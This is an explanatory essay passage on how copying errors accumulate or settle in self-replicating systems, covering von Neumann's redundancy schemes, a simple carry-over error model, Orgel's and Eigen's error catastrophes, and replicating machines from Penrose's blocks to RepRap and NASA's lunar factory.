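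In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, von Neumann proposed to solve this with redundancy. In the simplest scheme, three identical machines do the same job, and a component called a majority organ outputs whatever at least two of them agree on.

Suppose each machine is wrong with probability *η*, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3*η*²(1 − *η*), and all three with probability *η*³. These add up to 3*η*² − 2*η*³. The majority organ itself gives the wrong output with probability *ε*, so the final error is

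*η*′ = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³).

If each machine is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 3 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.001 = 2.8% of the time. A majority organ that fails 1% of the time raises this to 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.028, or about 3.7%. Building the whole arrangement in triplicate and voting again reduces the error further, but if the majority organ fails too often, the error grows with every round.

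| Round of voting | Error if the majority organ fails 1% of the time | Error if it fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before voting | 10% | 10% |
| First | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Second | 1.4% | 27.2% |
| Third | 1.06% | 30.9% |
| After many rounds | 1.03% | 50% |

An error of 50% means the output is no better than a coin toss. To find where the error settles, set *η*′ equal to *η*. Apart from 50%, the solutions are

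*η* = ½ [1 ± √((1 − 6*ε*)/(1 − 2*ε*))].

If majority organs fail with a probability *ε* of more than one sixth, the number under the root is negative and the error can only settle at 50%, so the scheme breaks down. Even below that threshold, the final error can't be less than *ε*, because the last organ itself fails with probability *ε*.

*On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) reports that Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that the error rate limit for three-input components is one sixth, at least in circuits where each output goes to only one place. The paper extends the result to any odd number of inputs. With five inputs, the limit is about 23%.

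Von Neumann's own proof for complete circuits needed much better components, with a failure rate below 0.73%. When a component computes something rather than voting on three versions of one answer, an error in any of its inputs may spoil the output, and the voting has to more than make up for this. The method also triples the circuit for every step, so a 160-step calculation would take around 10⁷⁶ components, which von Neumann compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

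He therefore proposed a second scheme, called multiplexing, in which a bundle of many wires carries each signal. The bundle means yes if at least 93% of its wires are on, and no if at most 7% are on. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles and recombines the wires so that a bundle that is mostly on gets closer to fully on.

This works if components fail less than about 1% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives a wrong or unclear result in about 3% of operations, while a bundle of 10,000 does so two or three times in ten billion. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which he called impractical for the technology of the day.

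Engineers took up the simpler scheme. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) analysed computers built from three identical modules and a voting circuit, where a module could range from a single logic gate to a whole computer.

All these figures assume that components fail independently and at a constant rate. Von Neumann called this unrealistic, since failure rates differ between components and drift over time. In a machine shop, shared errors are normal. If a shop sets three gauges from the same master bar, and the bar is 30 μm too long, all three gauges will give the same wrong reading.

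### A network that copies itself exactly

In October 2026 Norton implemented von Neumann's scheme in a network of threshold units. Each unit adds some of its inputs, subtracts others, and adds a fixed whole number. It outputs 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. A large fixed network of these units stores smaller networks in its memory and runs them.

One of the stored networks has 143 units and can reproduce. It reads its description, which is 3,150 binary digits long, once to build a new network in the next section of memory and again to copy the description. It then passes control to the new network. Every generation is identical to the first, digit for digit.

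The copies are exact because the totals are whole numbers. The unit's threshold is halfway between −1 and 0, so a disturbance smaller than one half never changes an output, and such disturbances don't accumulate. Norton contrasts this with trained neural networks that output approximations of their own parameters and lose information in every generation.

Random noise sometimes exceeds one half, so Norton also calculated how much noise a reproducing network can tolerate. The test case was a general-purpose computer of 36,080 stored units, which takes about 96 billion steps to reproduce. If the noise on each total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of up to 0.05, the computer completes a generation without error at least 99.9% of the time. Using three copies of every unit raises the tolerable noise to 0.148, and five copies raise it to 0.247.

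Replication is less effective against the kind of failure von Neumann studied, in which a unit gives the wrong output with a fixed probability regardless of its inputs. The more inputs a unit has, the lower the failure rate it can tolerate. Some units in Norton's computer have 256 inputs. For these, Norton proved that adding copies works if units fail less than about 0.07% of the time and makes things worse if they fail more than about 0.2% of the time. Splitting the units with the most inputs into groups with eight inputs each would raise the 0.07% limit to 2.3%.

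Like von Neumann's grid, the large network that runs the stored networks doesn't reproduce. Norton's probabilities also assume independent noise. If the noise is correlated or drifts, the proofs guarantee exact copying only while every disturbance stays within the margin.

### What a digital description protects

Suppose the description of a factory has a billion binary digits, and copying garbles one digit in a million at random. A single copy has about 1,000 mistakes. If the factory makes three copies and takes the majority for each digit, the chance of a mistake falls to about 3 in a trillion per digit, or one wrong digit in about 300 generations, provided the voting is reliable. The factory could also compare each new copy with the old one and redo any part that differs.

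A restoring stage can correct a bundle that is 95% on because the only permitted levels are fully on and fully off. This doesn't work directly on a steel shaft, because a shaft can have any diameter, and nothing about a 20.03 mm shaft shows that it should have been 20 mm. The description supplies the intended diameter. A machine that measures the shaft can then find the error and take another cut, even if the lathe that made the shaft was badly worn, so a fault in one machine's body need not reach its offspring.

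If the gauge used for this check is faulty, a new gauge made by comparison with it will have the same fault, so the factory will approve bad shafts in every generation even though its description remains perfect.

The description can, however, include methods for making references, such as the routine for scraping three plates flat, and numbers, such as the wavelength of a particular lamp. These can be copied as reliably as the rest of the description. A factory that can carry out the instructions can make new references without inheriting the errors of the old ones, but it still has to physically scrape, measure and correct them, and each step adds some error.

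## What happens to error over many generations of copying

A new machine inherits some errors from the machine that made it, and the work of making it adds others. A simple model keeps the two apart. If *e* is a machine's error, such as how far its slide strays from a straight line, then the error of its copy is

*e*(next) = *g* × *e* + *s*.

The carry-over factor, *g*, is the fraction of the parent's error that the copy inherits. The fresh error, *s*, is the error that each round of copying adds. The values used here are only illustrations, because nobody seems to have measured *g* for a whole machine over several generations. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024), which sets out a design for a replicator, doesn't estimate wear, because wear depends heavily on how the replicator is built.

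Suppose the first machine is 100 μm out, *g* is 0.2 and *s* is 2 μm. The copy's error is 0.2 × 100 + 2 = 22 μm. The next copy is 6.4 μm out and the one after that 3.3 μm. The error stops falling when each copy is exactly as bad as its parent, so that *e* = *ge* + *s*. This gives

*e* = *s*/(1 − *g*),

or 2.5 μm. The starting error doesn't appear in the formula. A first machine that was a whole millimetre out would lead to the same 2.5 μm, a generation or two later.

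If *g* is 1, each copy inherits all of its parent's error, and the error never levels off. Fresh errors that are all in the same direction add up to 60 μm after 30 generations. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of generations, reaching about 11 μm after 30. If *g* is 1.1, each generation also increases the error it inherits by 10%.

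| Generation | *g* = 0.2, from 100 μm | *g* = 1, random fresh error | *g* = 1, constant fresh error | *g* = 1.1, constant fresh error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 20 | 32 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 11 | 60 | 329 |

All the errors are in micrometres, *s* is 2 μm throughout, and the last three columns start from a perfect machine.

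A *g* below 1 guarantees that the error settles, but it may settle too high. With a constant *s* of 2 μm, the final error is 4 μm if *g* is 0.5, 20 μm if it is 0.9, and 200 μm if it is 0.99. (If the fresh errors are random, the formula becomes *s*/√(1 − *g*²), and a *g* of 0.9 gives only 4.6 μm.) Once *g* is small, lowering it further helps little. Reducing *g* from 0.2 to zero lowers the final error from 2.5 to 2 μm, while halving *s* cuts the final error in half.

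### What changes *g* and *s*

A machine that simply reproduces its own shape has a *g* of about 1. Geometry can increase *g*. In the earlier example, where one lathe cut ten spacers too long, *g* was 10 for the length of the row.

Methods of originating a shape reduce *g*. Scraping a new planing machine's tracks to match a plate made by the three-plate method brings *g* for flatness close to zero, and lapping also reduces it. In Kowalewski and colleagues' linkage, about a ninth of the error in the rods reached the tip.

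Measuring and adjusting also lower *g*. Suppose a builder measures each part and cuts it again, but the tool bends under load and removes only 80% of the error. *g* is then 0.2 after one correction and 0.04 after two. The second correction takes as long as the first, but with an *s* of 2 μm it reduces the final error only from 2.5 to 2.1 μm.

The machine's repeatability, temperature drift between measuring and cutting, and gauge noise set the fresh error, and further correction can't remove them. The software-corrected machine in the earlier example was still typically off by 2.2 μm, so a part cut on it starts with about that much fresh error, however accurate the machine's parent was.

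When a factory corrects parts against its gauges, the parts take on the gauges' errors. If each factory copies its gauges from those of the factory before, the gauges have a *g* of 1. A random error of 0.5 μm per copy then grows to about 2.7 μm after 30 generations, and a constant error of 0.5 μm per copy grows to 15 μm. A length standard made afresh from a wavelength of light has a *g* of zero.

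A real machine has many errors, each with its own *g*, and a single error with *g* above 1 can eventually ruin the line. Errors can also grow as they pass back and forth between different kinds of machine. Suppose a lathe that is 10 μm out makes a mill that is 30 μm out, and the mill passes half its error to the next lathe. That lathe is 15 μm out, 50% more than the first, even though the second step halved the error.

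### The recovery threshold

The model so far assumes that a bad machine passes on the same share of its error as a good one. That is probably too kind to bad machines. Slides that are far out of true bind and jerk, and parts that don't sit properly in their clamps move during the cut. A term in *e*² allows for this:

*e*(next) = 2 + 0.2*e* + 0.005*e*².

The new term adds only 0.03 μm to the copy's error when the parent machine is 2.5 μm out, but 50 μm when the parent is 100 μm out, so that copy is 72 μm out instead of 22. The line still recovers, though more slowly. The next three generations are 42, 19 and 7.8 μm out, and the error settles near 2.5 μm as before.

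Setting *e*(next) equal to *e* gives two solutions, about 2.5 μm and about 157 μm. The larger is the recovery threshold. The error in a line of machines grows each generation if it is above this threshold and shrinks if it is between the two solutions.

If the first machine has an error of 150 μm, the error shrinks to 145, 135 and then 121 μm in its descendants, and is under 4 μm by the ninth generation. An initial error of 165 μm grows to 171, 183 and then 205 μm, and exceeds 3 mm by the seventh generation. Near the threshold, a builder would have to measure changes of a few micrometres to tell whether the error was shrinking or growing.

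The threshold also depends on the fresh error, as the next table shows for the same equation with different values of *s*.

| Fresh error (μm) | Error settles at (μm) | Recovery threshold (μm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 157 |
| 10 | 14 | 146 |
| 20 | 31 | 129 |
| 30 | 60 | 100 |
| More than 32 | Never settles | None |

As *s* rises, the two levels approach each other, and they meet at 80 μm when *s* reaches 32 μm. If *s* is any larger, every line deteriorates, even one that starts with a perfect machine. A factory that lost control of its temperature could therefore start to decline without any change in its machines or methods.

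The figure of 157 μm comes entirely from the numbers chosen for the equation. Watt's cylinder was 9,500 μm out, and machines improved over the following decades. People with scrapers and three plates could correct work that no machine of the time could have cut accurately, so *g* stayed low even when the machines were very inaccurate. A factory that can correct its parts only with its own machines is more likely to have a threshold. Getting back below that threshold would require a method that doesn't rely on those machines.

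### Enzymes that make enzymes

Biologists have used the same equation for decades. A cell makes its proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines that read a copy of the genetic instructions. Ribosomes contain proteins, so they make parts for the next ribosomes. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that faulty ribosomes could make faultier ones until the cell dies. He proposed this process, called the error catastrophe, as a cause of ageing.

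*Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives Orgel's equation, in which the next error rate is *α* times the present one, plus *E*. The rate rises without limit if *α* is 1 or more, and otherwise levels off at *E*/(1 − *α*). This equation is the same as the machine model, with *α* in place of *g* and *E* in place of *s*. Orgel later reconsidered the feedback and accepted that errors could settle at a level that cells survive.

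Hoffmann (1974) and Kirkwood and Holliday (1975) developed more detailed models of protein-making. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016), which applies the idea to space probes, summarizes their main result. Ribosomes below a critical level of accuracy deteriorate from generation to generation until the cell can't make proteins, while the error rate of more accurate ribosomes converges to a steady value. *The Possible Role of Assignment Catalysts* (Bedian, 1982) adds that a system accurate enough to be stable can still end up in a second steady state, full of errors, if it starts badly. The starting point also matters for the recovery threshold, but there the error of machines that start badly keeps growing instead of leveling off.

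Most experiments suggest that error in living cells levels off rather than growing without limit. *Clonal Selection in Cultured Human Fibroblasts*, by Wojtyk and Goldstein, describes work in which Gallant and co-workers gave bacteria streptomycin, a drug that makes ribosomes misread their instructions. The error rate levelled off at 50 times normal. The bacteria grew more slowly but didn't die out, so any threshold beyond which errors would keep growing was higher than that.

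Wojtyk and Goldstein followed skin cells from a healthy 11-year-old boy as they divided in culture. At 13 stages they broke open some of the cells and gave the extract an artificial message that codes for only one amino acid, phenylalanine. They then measured how often the ribosomes put in leucine by mistake. The error rate fell from 0.27% after 22 doublings to 0.025% after 74, by which time the cells had almost stopped dividing. Orgel's theory predicts that the rate should rise as the culture ages.

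When Wojtyk and Goldstein grew 12 families of cells, each from a single cell, the error rate stayed the same in ten and rose three- to fivefold in two. They concluded that the more accurate families divided more vigorously and took over the mixed culture.

A machine builder could use the same effect. Suppose *g* is 1 and each copy has an independent random error of 2 μm. If the builder makes ten copies, measures them and uses only the one closest to the design as the next parent, a line that has drifted well away from the design moves back by about 3 μm per generation on average. If the builder's gauge is right, the line then stays near its design, even though no single copying step corrects any error.

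Other studies from the 1980s, including work on mouse and rat livers listed in *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity*, also found no increase in errors with age. Zheng and colleagues caution that the older techniques may have missed errors in scarce proteins, and that ribosomes may behave differently in a test tube. The review *Proteostasis and ageing dissidence* now describes protein-making as increasingly error-prone with age. According to *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis*, the case against Orgel rested mainly on theory and on work with bacteria.

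Zheng and colleagues looked for a link between error rate and lifespan in 235 strains of yeast. They found none across all the strains, but a fairly strong one (a correlation of −0.55) among the longest-lived tenth. They had predicted this pattern because they expected most short-lived strains to die of something else before errors could matter. The correlation is based on only about two dozen strains, but a direct test supports the link. Replacing one gene in a standard strain with another strain's version lowered its error rate by about 8% and lengthened its life by about 9%.

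None of this shows that the error rate keeps climbing, because more errors could shorten life even if the rate settled at a harmful level. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that *α* may be less than 1. They used 1.5 in their simulations because Orgel's original proposal requires a value above 1, not because anyone had measured it.

### Eigen's limit on copying information

Biologists also use the term error catastrophe for a limit on genetic copying that Manfred Eigen, another chemist, published in 1971. Velten, Pinheiro and Castro e Silva (2024), in *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics*, give a short derivation. An organism carries a message of *L* digits and leaves *σ* offspring in its place. Copying garbles each digit with probability *p*, and a single mistake kills the offspring. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>, so the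 population grows only if *σ*(1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup> is more than 1. When *p* is small, this becomes

*L* < ln *σ* / *p*.

With two offspring and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 69 digits. A population with 68 digits grows by about 1% per generation, while one with 69 very slowly dies out. If the offspring can survive one mistake but not two, the limit rises to 167 digits.

In Eigen's model, a mistake in the message doesn't make the copying less accurate, whereas in Orgel's, the ribosomes can deteriorate while the genes stay perfect. The error rates are also very different. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* gives an average of about one mistake in 10,000 for ribosomes and one in 100 million for DNA copying.

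A factory with a digital description can stay well within Eigen's limit. If each copying garbles one digit in a million of the earlier billion-digit description, *pL* is 1,000, far above the limit of 0.69 for two offspring. Taking the majority of three copies lowers the error rate to about 3 in a trillion and *pL* to 0.003.

A factory that measures a bad shaft can throw it away and make another, so the number of parts doesn't limit a self-replicating machine in the way that the number of digits limits Eigen's organism. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on a personal website, concludes that a self-replicating space probe with thousands of parts can tolerate only a very small error rate per part, but it uses Eigen's formula, which treats every faulty part as fatal.

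### A robot arm that builds robot arms

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, studied when machines can keep reproducing generation after generation. They gave each machine a generation rank, which is roughly the number of further generations that can descend from it. They proved that in most cases a machine's offspring have a lower rank than the machine, and that later generations can't regain what is lost. For example, if at most three generations can descend from a machine, at most two can descend from its offspring.

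They also proved that a line avoids this decline if and only if its first machine reaches a certain threshold rank. This makes von Neumann's complexity threshold precise. They used this result to derive the least information needed to specify a machine whose descendants don't degenerate. The theorem applies to any machines that make other machines, but it doesn't identify what a particular design lacks.

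To apply the theory, Kabamba and colleagues simulated a two-jointed robot arm that moves in a plane. The arm assembles another arm from parts, and it succeeds if every part is within a set tolerance. Because of the way the arm moves, errors grew from one generation to the next until reproduction failed. When the arm sensed and corrected its errors, reproduction succeeded. The calculated thresholds agreed with both results.

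A simple example with made-up numbers shows how such errors can grow. Suppose a simpler arm's shoulder is 0.01 milliradians off its proper angle. At a reach of 500 mm, the arm places a part 0.005 mm to one side. If that part sets the angle of the next arm's shoulder and sits only 100 mm from a pivot already in place, the next shoulder is 0.05 milliradians off. The error therefore grows fivefold with each copy (*g* = 5), giving placing errors of 0.005, 0.025, 0.125, 0.625 and 3.1 mm. With a tolerance of 1 mm, the fifth copy fails.

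Now suppose a camera checks where the part is, and the arm nudges it to within 0.1 mm of the right place. The next shoulder is then at most 1 milliradian off, whatever its parent's error. The first few copies are worse than they would have been without the camera, because the original arm was more precise than the camera, but the error never exceeds 1 milliradian. If the arms also had to build their own cameras, the cameras' errors would have a *g* too.

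### Castings of castings

Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, is less hopeful about correction. He gives the example of using a mould to make a casting, then using that casting to make the next mould, and so on. Each step adds random flaws. The process has a *g* of about 1, because each copy's only reference is the one before it. Castings also shrink as they cool, by about 1% for iron, so after 30 rounds a 100 mm iron part would be 74 mm long.

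Chirikjian suggests using symmetry to catch errors, much as a check digit reveals a mistake in a message. When a part is meant to be symmetrical, random flaws affect its matching areas differently, so the builder can find the flaws by comparing those areas and then restore the symmetry.

Using a part's symmetry to correct errors would slow the drift without stopping it. Suppose a part has four matching arms, and each casting gives every arm an independent random error of 2 μm. If the builder resets all four to their average length, each generation adds only 1 μm of random error to that average. After 30 generations, the arms are typically off by 5.5 μm, compared with 11 μm without resetting, and the error is still growing. Symmetry doesn't help with shrinkage, because the smaller part is still symmetrical. The builder could catch both errors by comparing the arms with the length in the original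 design.

Chirikjian nevertheless expects machines to lose function over the generations "almost always", whatever correction methods their builders use. He doesn't derive this from a model, and it doesn't follow from the model used here. His prediction is right for a line of castings and for anything else with a *g* of 1 or more. If *g* is low enough for every important property, the error levels off and the hundredth machine works as well as the tenth.

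His prediction is more plausible for properties that nobody checks. A factory might inspect every dimension of a shaft but not the hardness of its steel or the stresses locked inside it. Suppose such a property has a *g* of 1, and each generation adds a random error a tenth as large as the machine can tolerate. The accumulated error would typically take about 100 generations to reach the limit, and parts would pass every inspection in the meantime. Then machines would begin to fail, and the factory would have to find the cause and add a test for it.

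Chirikjian also thinks that a line of machines can be worth starting even if it later fails. For mining and building in space, he would consider it a tremendous success if a system multiplied the original effort by 10 to 100 before it stopped replicating. He worries more about machines that never stop. Seven generations of doubling turn one machine into 128. Even with a *g* of 1.1 and 2 μm of fresh error each generation, the seventh generation would be only 19 μm out.

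## What the replicating machines built so far have shown

Engineers have been building machines that copy themselves, in some sense, since the 1950s. Most of these machines assemble their copies from parts that people made elsewhere, and few lines of descent have got beyond the first or second copy. We therefore can't use their results to work out a carry-over factor for a whole machine. But their designs show several ways to stop one machine's errors from reaching the next.

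### Wooden blocks and model trains

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose described his first self-reproducing device in 1957. *From Idea to Reality* describes it as a set of wooden blocks of two shapes, A and B, in a channel too low for them to pass one another. An A and a B could hook together in either order, A-B or B-A. When Penrose shook the channel, loose blocks collided but never linked. If he first put in a linked pair, the blocks that hit it tipped into position and hooked together, always in the same order as the original pair.

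The blocks pass on only their order. If a hook on the first pair has worn by half a millimetre, the next pair's hooks are still the size Penrose cut them, because its blocks came from his workshop. The carry-over factor *g* for hook size is therefore zero. The line could continue without losing precision for as long as Penrose had blocks, but all the precision came from his woodwork.

Homer Jacobson, a chemistry professor in New York, used a model railway to demonstrate self-replication in 1958. Two kinds of motorized car circled an oval track with sidings. One kind carried the assembly instructions in a mechanism based on the punched card, and the other sensed passing cars and switched the points. A coupled pair on one siding, the parent, picked out a car of each kind from the traffic and steered them onto the next siding, where they formed a second pair. The rails guided every car into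 place, so the parent only had to switch the points at the right moment. The parent also didn't have to copy the instructions, because each instruction car already contained them.

Jacobson knew how much he had built into the cars. He wrote that living things are complex assemblies of simple parts, while his models were "simple assemblies of complex parts".

### Robots that assemble robots

In 2002 Matt Moses, a student at the University of New Mexico, designed a robot that moved along three straight axes and was made of 16 types of snap-fit part. According to Jones and colleagues, it could build a copy of itself from a supply of these parts, but its structure wasn't stiff enough and it needed outside help to finish.

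Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built several robots of this kind. Freitas and Merkle credit the group with what appear to be the first mobile self-replicating machines made of LEGO. LEGO bricks grip each other because the factory moulds them to within about a hundredth of a millimetre, so a robot made of these bricks starts with parts far more precise than its movements.

In 2003 the group built a robot that assembled a copy of itself in 135 seconds from ready-made subsystems, using three assembly stations. *Robotic self-replication* (Lee and Chirikjian, 2007) describes a later robot that puts together six simpler subsystems. The robot in *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control* (Eno, Mace and colleagues, 2007) replicated itself without a computer, but only in surroundings laid out for the task.

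At Cornell University, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues built robots from identical cubes. According to *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (Zyga, 2007), each cube was 10 cm across, weighed 625 grams and contained a motor that swivelled one half against the other. Electromagnets on the faces held the cubes together. In the 2005 version, a tower of four cubes bent over, picked up new cubes and stacked them into a second tower. This took about two and a half minutes, and people kept refilling the two places where the tower collected its cubes, according to *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009).

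When a tower of motorized cubes builds a copy of itself, the top can be several millimetres out of place if the bottom cube stops turning one degree short. The new tower doesn't inherit that error, provided the cubes still connect, because each cube has its own motor and factory-made faces.

### Parts that snap into place

A snap-fit part can end up positioned more precisely than the robot can place it. Suppose a part has tapered pegs, and its socket catches them anywhere within 2 mm of the right spot. As the pegs slide in, the taper pushes the part sideways until it sits within 0.05 mm of where it should be. The robot's grip has to give a little so the part can move.

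A robot that misses by 0.2 mm and one that misses by 1.5 mm make equally good joints, so the error isn't passed on to the robots they build. A robot that misses by 3 mm can't seat the part, but a simple switch can detect that failure. Norton's self-copying network also depends on a margin within which disturbances don't affect the result.

Neil Gershenfeld's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) builds large structures from small lattice cells that lock together. Some of the group's robots walk along the structure as they extend it, so every step starts from a cell that is already in place. Because the robots use the lattice as their position reference, they can build something much bigger than themselves without a long, accurate arm.

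This corrects the robot's errors but not those of the cells, which get their size from the mould or cutter that made them. The cells' errors add up along a row as the spacers' did, however carefully the robot assembles it. A bias shared by every cell from one mould does the most damage. A robot that also had to make its own moulds would face the problem of castings made from castings.

A part can also fit perfectly and still be the wrong part. In 2005 Saul Griffith and colleagues at MIT built a system that could reject wrong parts. *Machines making other machines* (Levine, 2005) describes its small robotic blocks, which drifted at random on a shaking air table. Each block had powered hooks, sensors to identify its neighbours and a program that determined which ones to hold. A string of blocks in the right order served as a pattern for further strings. Blocks that met the wrong partner didn't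 stick, and further rules removed wrong blocks that had got into a string.

Levine doesn't give an error rate, but an invented example shows how much such checking can help. If each block has a one-in-ten chance of being the wrong kind, 41% of five-block strings contain a mistake. If the blocks detect and release 99% of wrong partners, that falls to about 0.6%. The checking works because a block is either the right kind or the wrong kind, so it wouldn't detect gradual wear in the hook of a block of the right kind.

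*Mechanical Self-replication* describes a computer simulation of six kinds of machine built from five kinds of block. The blocks can occupy only whole-number positions, never rotate, and never separate once glued, so no dimension can drift.

### The printer that prints its own parts

Unlike all these machines, RepRap makes some of its own parts, by melting a plastic filament and laying it down in layers. Adrian Bowyer, who started the project at the University of Bath, meant for people to assemble the printer in exchange for the useful things it could print, much as bees pollinate flowers in exchange for nectar.

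A commercial printer made the plastic parts of the first production model, Darwin, in 2007. Darwin then printed a set of parts for a second machine. According to Sells, who designed Darwin's mechanics, the printing took about 100 hours, and a colleague needed another 20 hours to assemble the copy. The total cost was about £300. On 29 May 2008 the second machine printed its first part, a belt tensioner for itself, in about 20 minutes.

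Darwin printed 48% of its own parts if nuts, bolts and washers are excluded, and 13% if they are included. Sells counted each motor or circuit board as one part, so even the 13% figure overstates how self-sufficient the machine was.

The bought parts also provided most of Darwin's precision. Steel bars kept the motion straight, threaded rods from a hardware shop raised and lowered the bed, and toothed belts moved the print head. Even a roughly made pulley with eight teeth moves its belt by eight teeth per turn. Its flaws make the motion uneven within each turn but hardly change the distance covered in a full one. The belt therefore set the scale of whatever Darwin printed, and a copy with a new belt from the same factory would print at nearly the same scale.

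Sells measured how closely the axes returned to the same position. The vertical axis repeated to within 0.01 mm and the horizontal axes to within 0.06 mm, slightly worse than the target of 0.05 mm. Printing added other errors. Large parts in ABS, a common plastic, curled at the edges as they cooled, and some small holes needed cleaning up with a drill.

The design made up for this with adjusting screws, and a person checked each printed part with callipers. Jones and colleagues conclude that RepRap's copies don't degenerate, but acknowledge that this depends on callipers the machine can't make. They thought it would be possible to build in a light-based calibration system, but called this "a heroic effort" for little gain, since the printer needed so many other bought parts.

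Their reasoning is sound as long as someone keeps measuring against good callipers. The experimental evidence is much weaker. Jones and colleagues report that the second machine was within tolerance of the first and worked just as well, but this covers only one round of copying. Sells says that the second machine demonstrated "replication without degeneracy" by making one of its own parts, a belt tensioner, but that part doesn't need much accuracy. The third machine was still unfinished when he wrote.

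By 2010 the team estimated that there were about 4,500 RepRaps and related printers in the world. They couldn't tell how many had come from other RepRaps, because people also made the parts on commercial printers or cut them from sheet material. The estimate therefore shows that the design was popular, but not that it survived many generations of copying.

Closure can conflict with precision, as it did with bearings. Darwin could print its own plain plastic bearings, but they wore out quickly, so Sells held each one with a single bolt to make it easy to replace. The next model, Mendel, used purchased rolling bearings for robustness. Some users went back to plain ones, which raised the self-made share from 48% to 57%. Sells projected that three more print heads, for resin, flexible plastic and metal, could eventually raise Darwin's share to 94%. The parts it still couldn't make would include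 motors, some electronics and a heating element.

### Later RepRaps

Students at the University of Bristol developed RepRap further in three yearly projects from 2014 to 2016. *Realisation of Self-Replicating Production Resources Through Tight Coupling of Manufacturing Technologies* (Goudswaard, Hicks and colleagues, 2017) reports that the self-made share, again not counting fasteners, rose from 38% in the starting designs to 73% in the last machine. The second machine could mill wood fibreboard as well as print, to an accuracy of 0.27 mm. The third could do the same to 0.11 mm, and its frame was more than twice as stiff.

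These machines got better with each generation because the students redesigned them. The 2016 team, for example, made the large frame pieces from fibreboard because big plastic prints were slow and often failed. The teams also bought their milling tools. The figures show how quickly people can improve a design, but not how accuracy would have changed if each machine had copied the one before.

*The use of self-replicated parts for improving the design and the accuracy* (Minetola, Galati and colleagues, 2018) describes four teams that modified low-cost Prusa printers, mostly with parts printed on the same machines. Each team then printed a test piece, which was measured to within a few micrometres by a coordinate measuring machine, a device that touches a part with a probe at many points. The best printer was nearly as accurate as an expensive professional one, but two of the four were no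 more accurate than a basic model.

A good printer can evidently contain printed parts. But Minetola and colleagues didn't compare the printers with an unmodified Prusa, and each team chose its own print settings, so the new parts may not explain the good result. No one used the improved printers to make another generation, either.

### The degree of self-replication

Stacking four motorized cubes is plainly easier than building a robot from ore. Chirikjian measures the difference with what he calls the degree of self-replication:

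degree = complexity of the whole system / complexity of its parts.

When the parts differ, he suggests dividing by the complexity of the most complicated one. He leaves open how to measure complexity, which could be the number of components or manufacturing steps, or the energy needed to make something.

For machines built from a few modules, the choice of complexity measure hardly matters. Any count that adds up the modules makes four identical cubes four times as complex as one, so Cornell's tower has a degree of 4. Jacobson's two cars can't have a degree above 2, because the pair is at most twice as complex as the more complex car.

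| System | What the builders supplied | Copying shown | Degree, adding up the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's first blocks | Shaped wooden blocks | Pairs, for as long as blocks last | 2 |
| Jacobson's railway | Two kinds of motorized car, and the track | A second pair of cars | At most 2 |
| Cornell's tower (2005) | Identical motorized cubes | A second tower | 4 |
| Johns Hopkins robot (2007) | Six subsystems | A second robot | At most 6 |
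| RepRap's Darwin | Filament, motors, rods, belts, electronics, fasteners | A second printer, which made one part | From a handful to hundreds |

RepRap's degree depends almost entirely on how its electronics are counted. Suppose a printer has 500 simple parts and four identical circuit boards. If each board counts as one part, the degree is 504. If each board counts as 100,000 parts because of the transistors in its chips, the degree is 400,500/100,000, or about 4.

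Chirikjian puts the machines built so far at "tens or hundreds" and a bacterium at perhaps millions. The first figure looks high for the module-based machines, although he would allow a higher one to account for what parts can do only in combination. A robot that cast or printed its parts from sand and other raw materials could come much closer to the bacterium's figure.

The measure also leaves out precision. A ball bearing has only a dozen or so pieces, all of simple shape, so it adds little to the complexity of a machine's parts. But its balls have to be round to within a fraction of a micrometre, and few factories can make them. A replicator could therefore score high on the measure even if nearly all its precision came from bought parts.

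### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980 a NASA study group designed a seed factory of about 100 tonnes that would land on the Moon, mine the soil for raw materials and build a copy of itself in about a year. Jones and colleagues describe the two models that the group discussed. In one, a set of different machines together makes every machine in the set. In the other, a single device makes all its own parts, which is much harder because most machine tools do only one kind of job.

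The group estimated closure at 90 to 96%, as mentioned earlier. The rest, including ball bearings and precision instruments, would come from Earth, at least at first. If closure is measured by mass, each 100-tonne copy would need 4 to 10 tonnes of imports. Ten years of doubling would produce 1,023 new factories and require about 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes of imports.

Importing these parts would also keep the factories accurate, since the thousandth factory would get its bearings and instruments from the same kind of supplier as the first. But the growth in factories on the Moon would then depend on how fast Earth could make and ship precision parts.

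### Factories where robots build robots

Industrial robots have helped build other robots for more than forty years. Freitas and Merkle describe a plant that the Japanese firm Fanuc opened in January 1981, where about 100 staff supervised robots that made other robots. For one or two of its three daily shifts, nobody attended the machines. The plant lost money and eventually closed, but Fanuc tried again in 1998 with a new factory, where a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a vision sensor and six force sensors to correct random errors in position.

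The sensors in Fanuc's robots, like the tapered pegs in snap-fit ones, let a robot make a good joint even when it or the part starts slightly out of place. Neither sensors nor pegs make the part more accurate, and Fanuc's robots assembled parts that had already been made.

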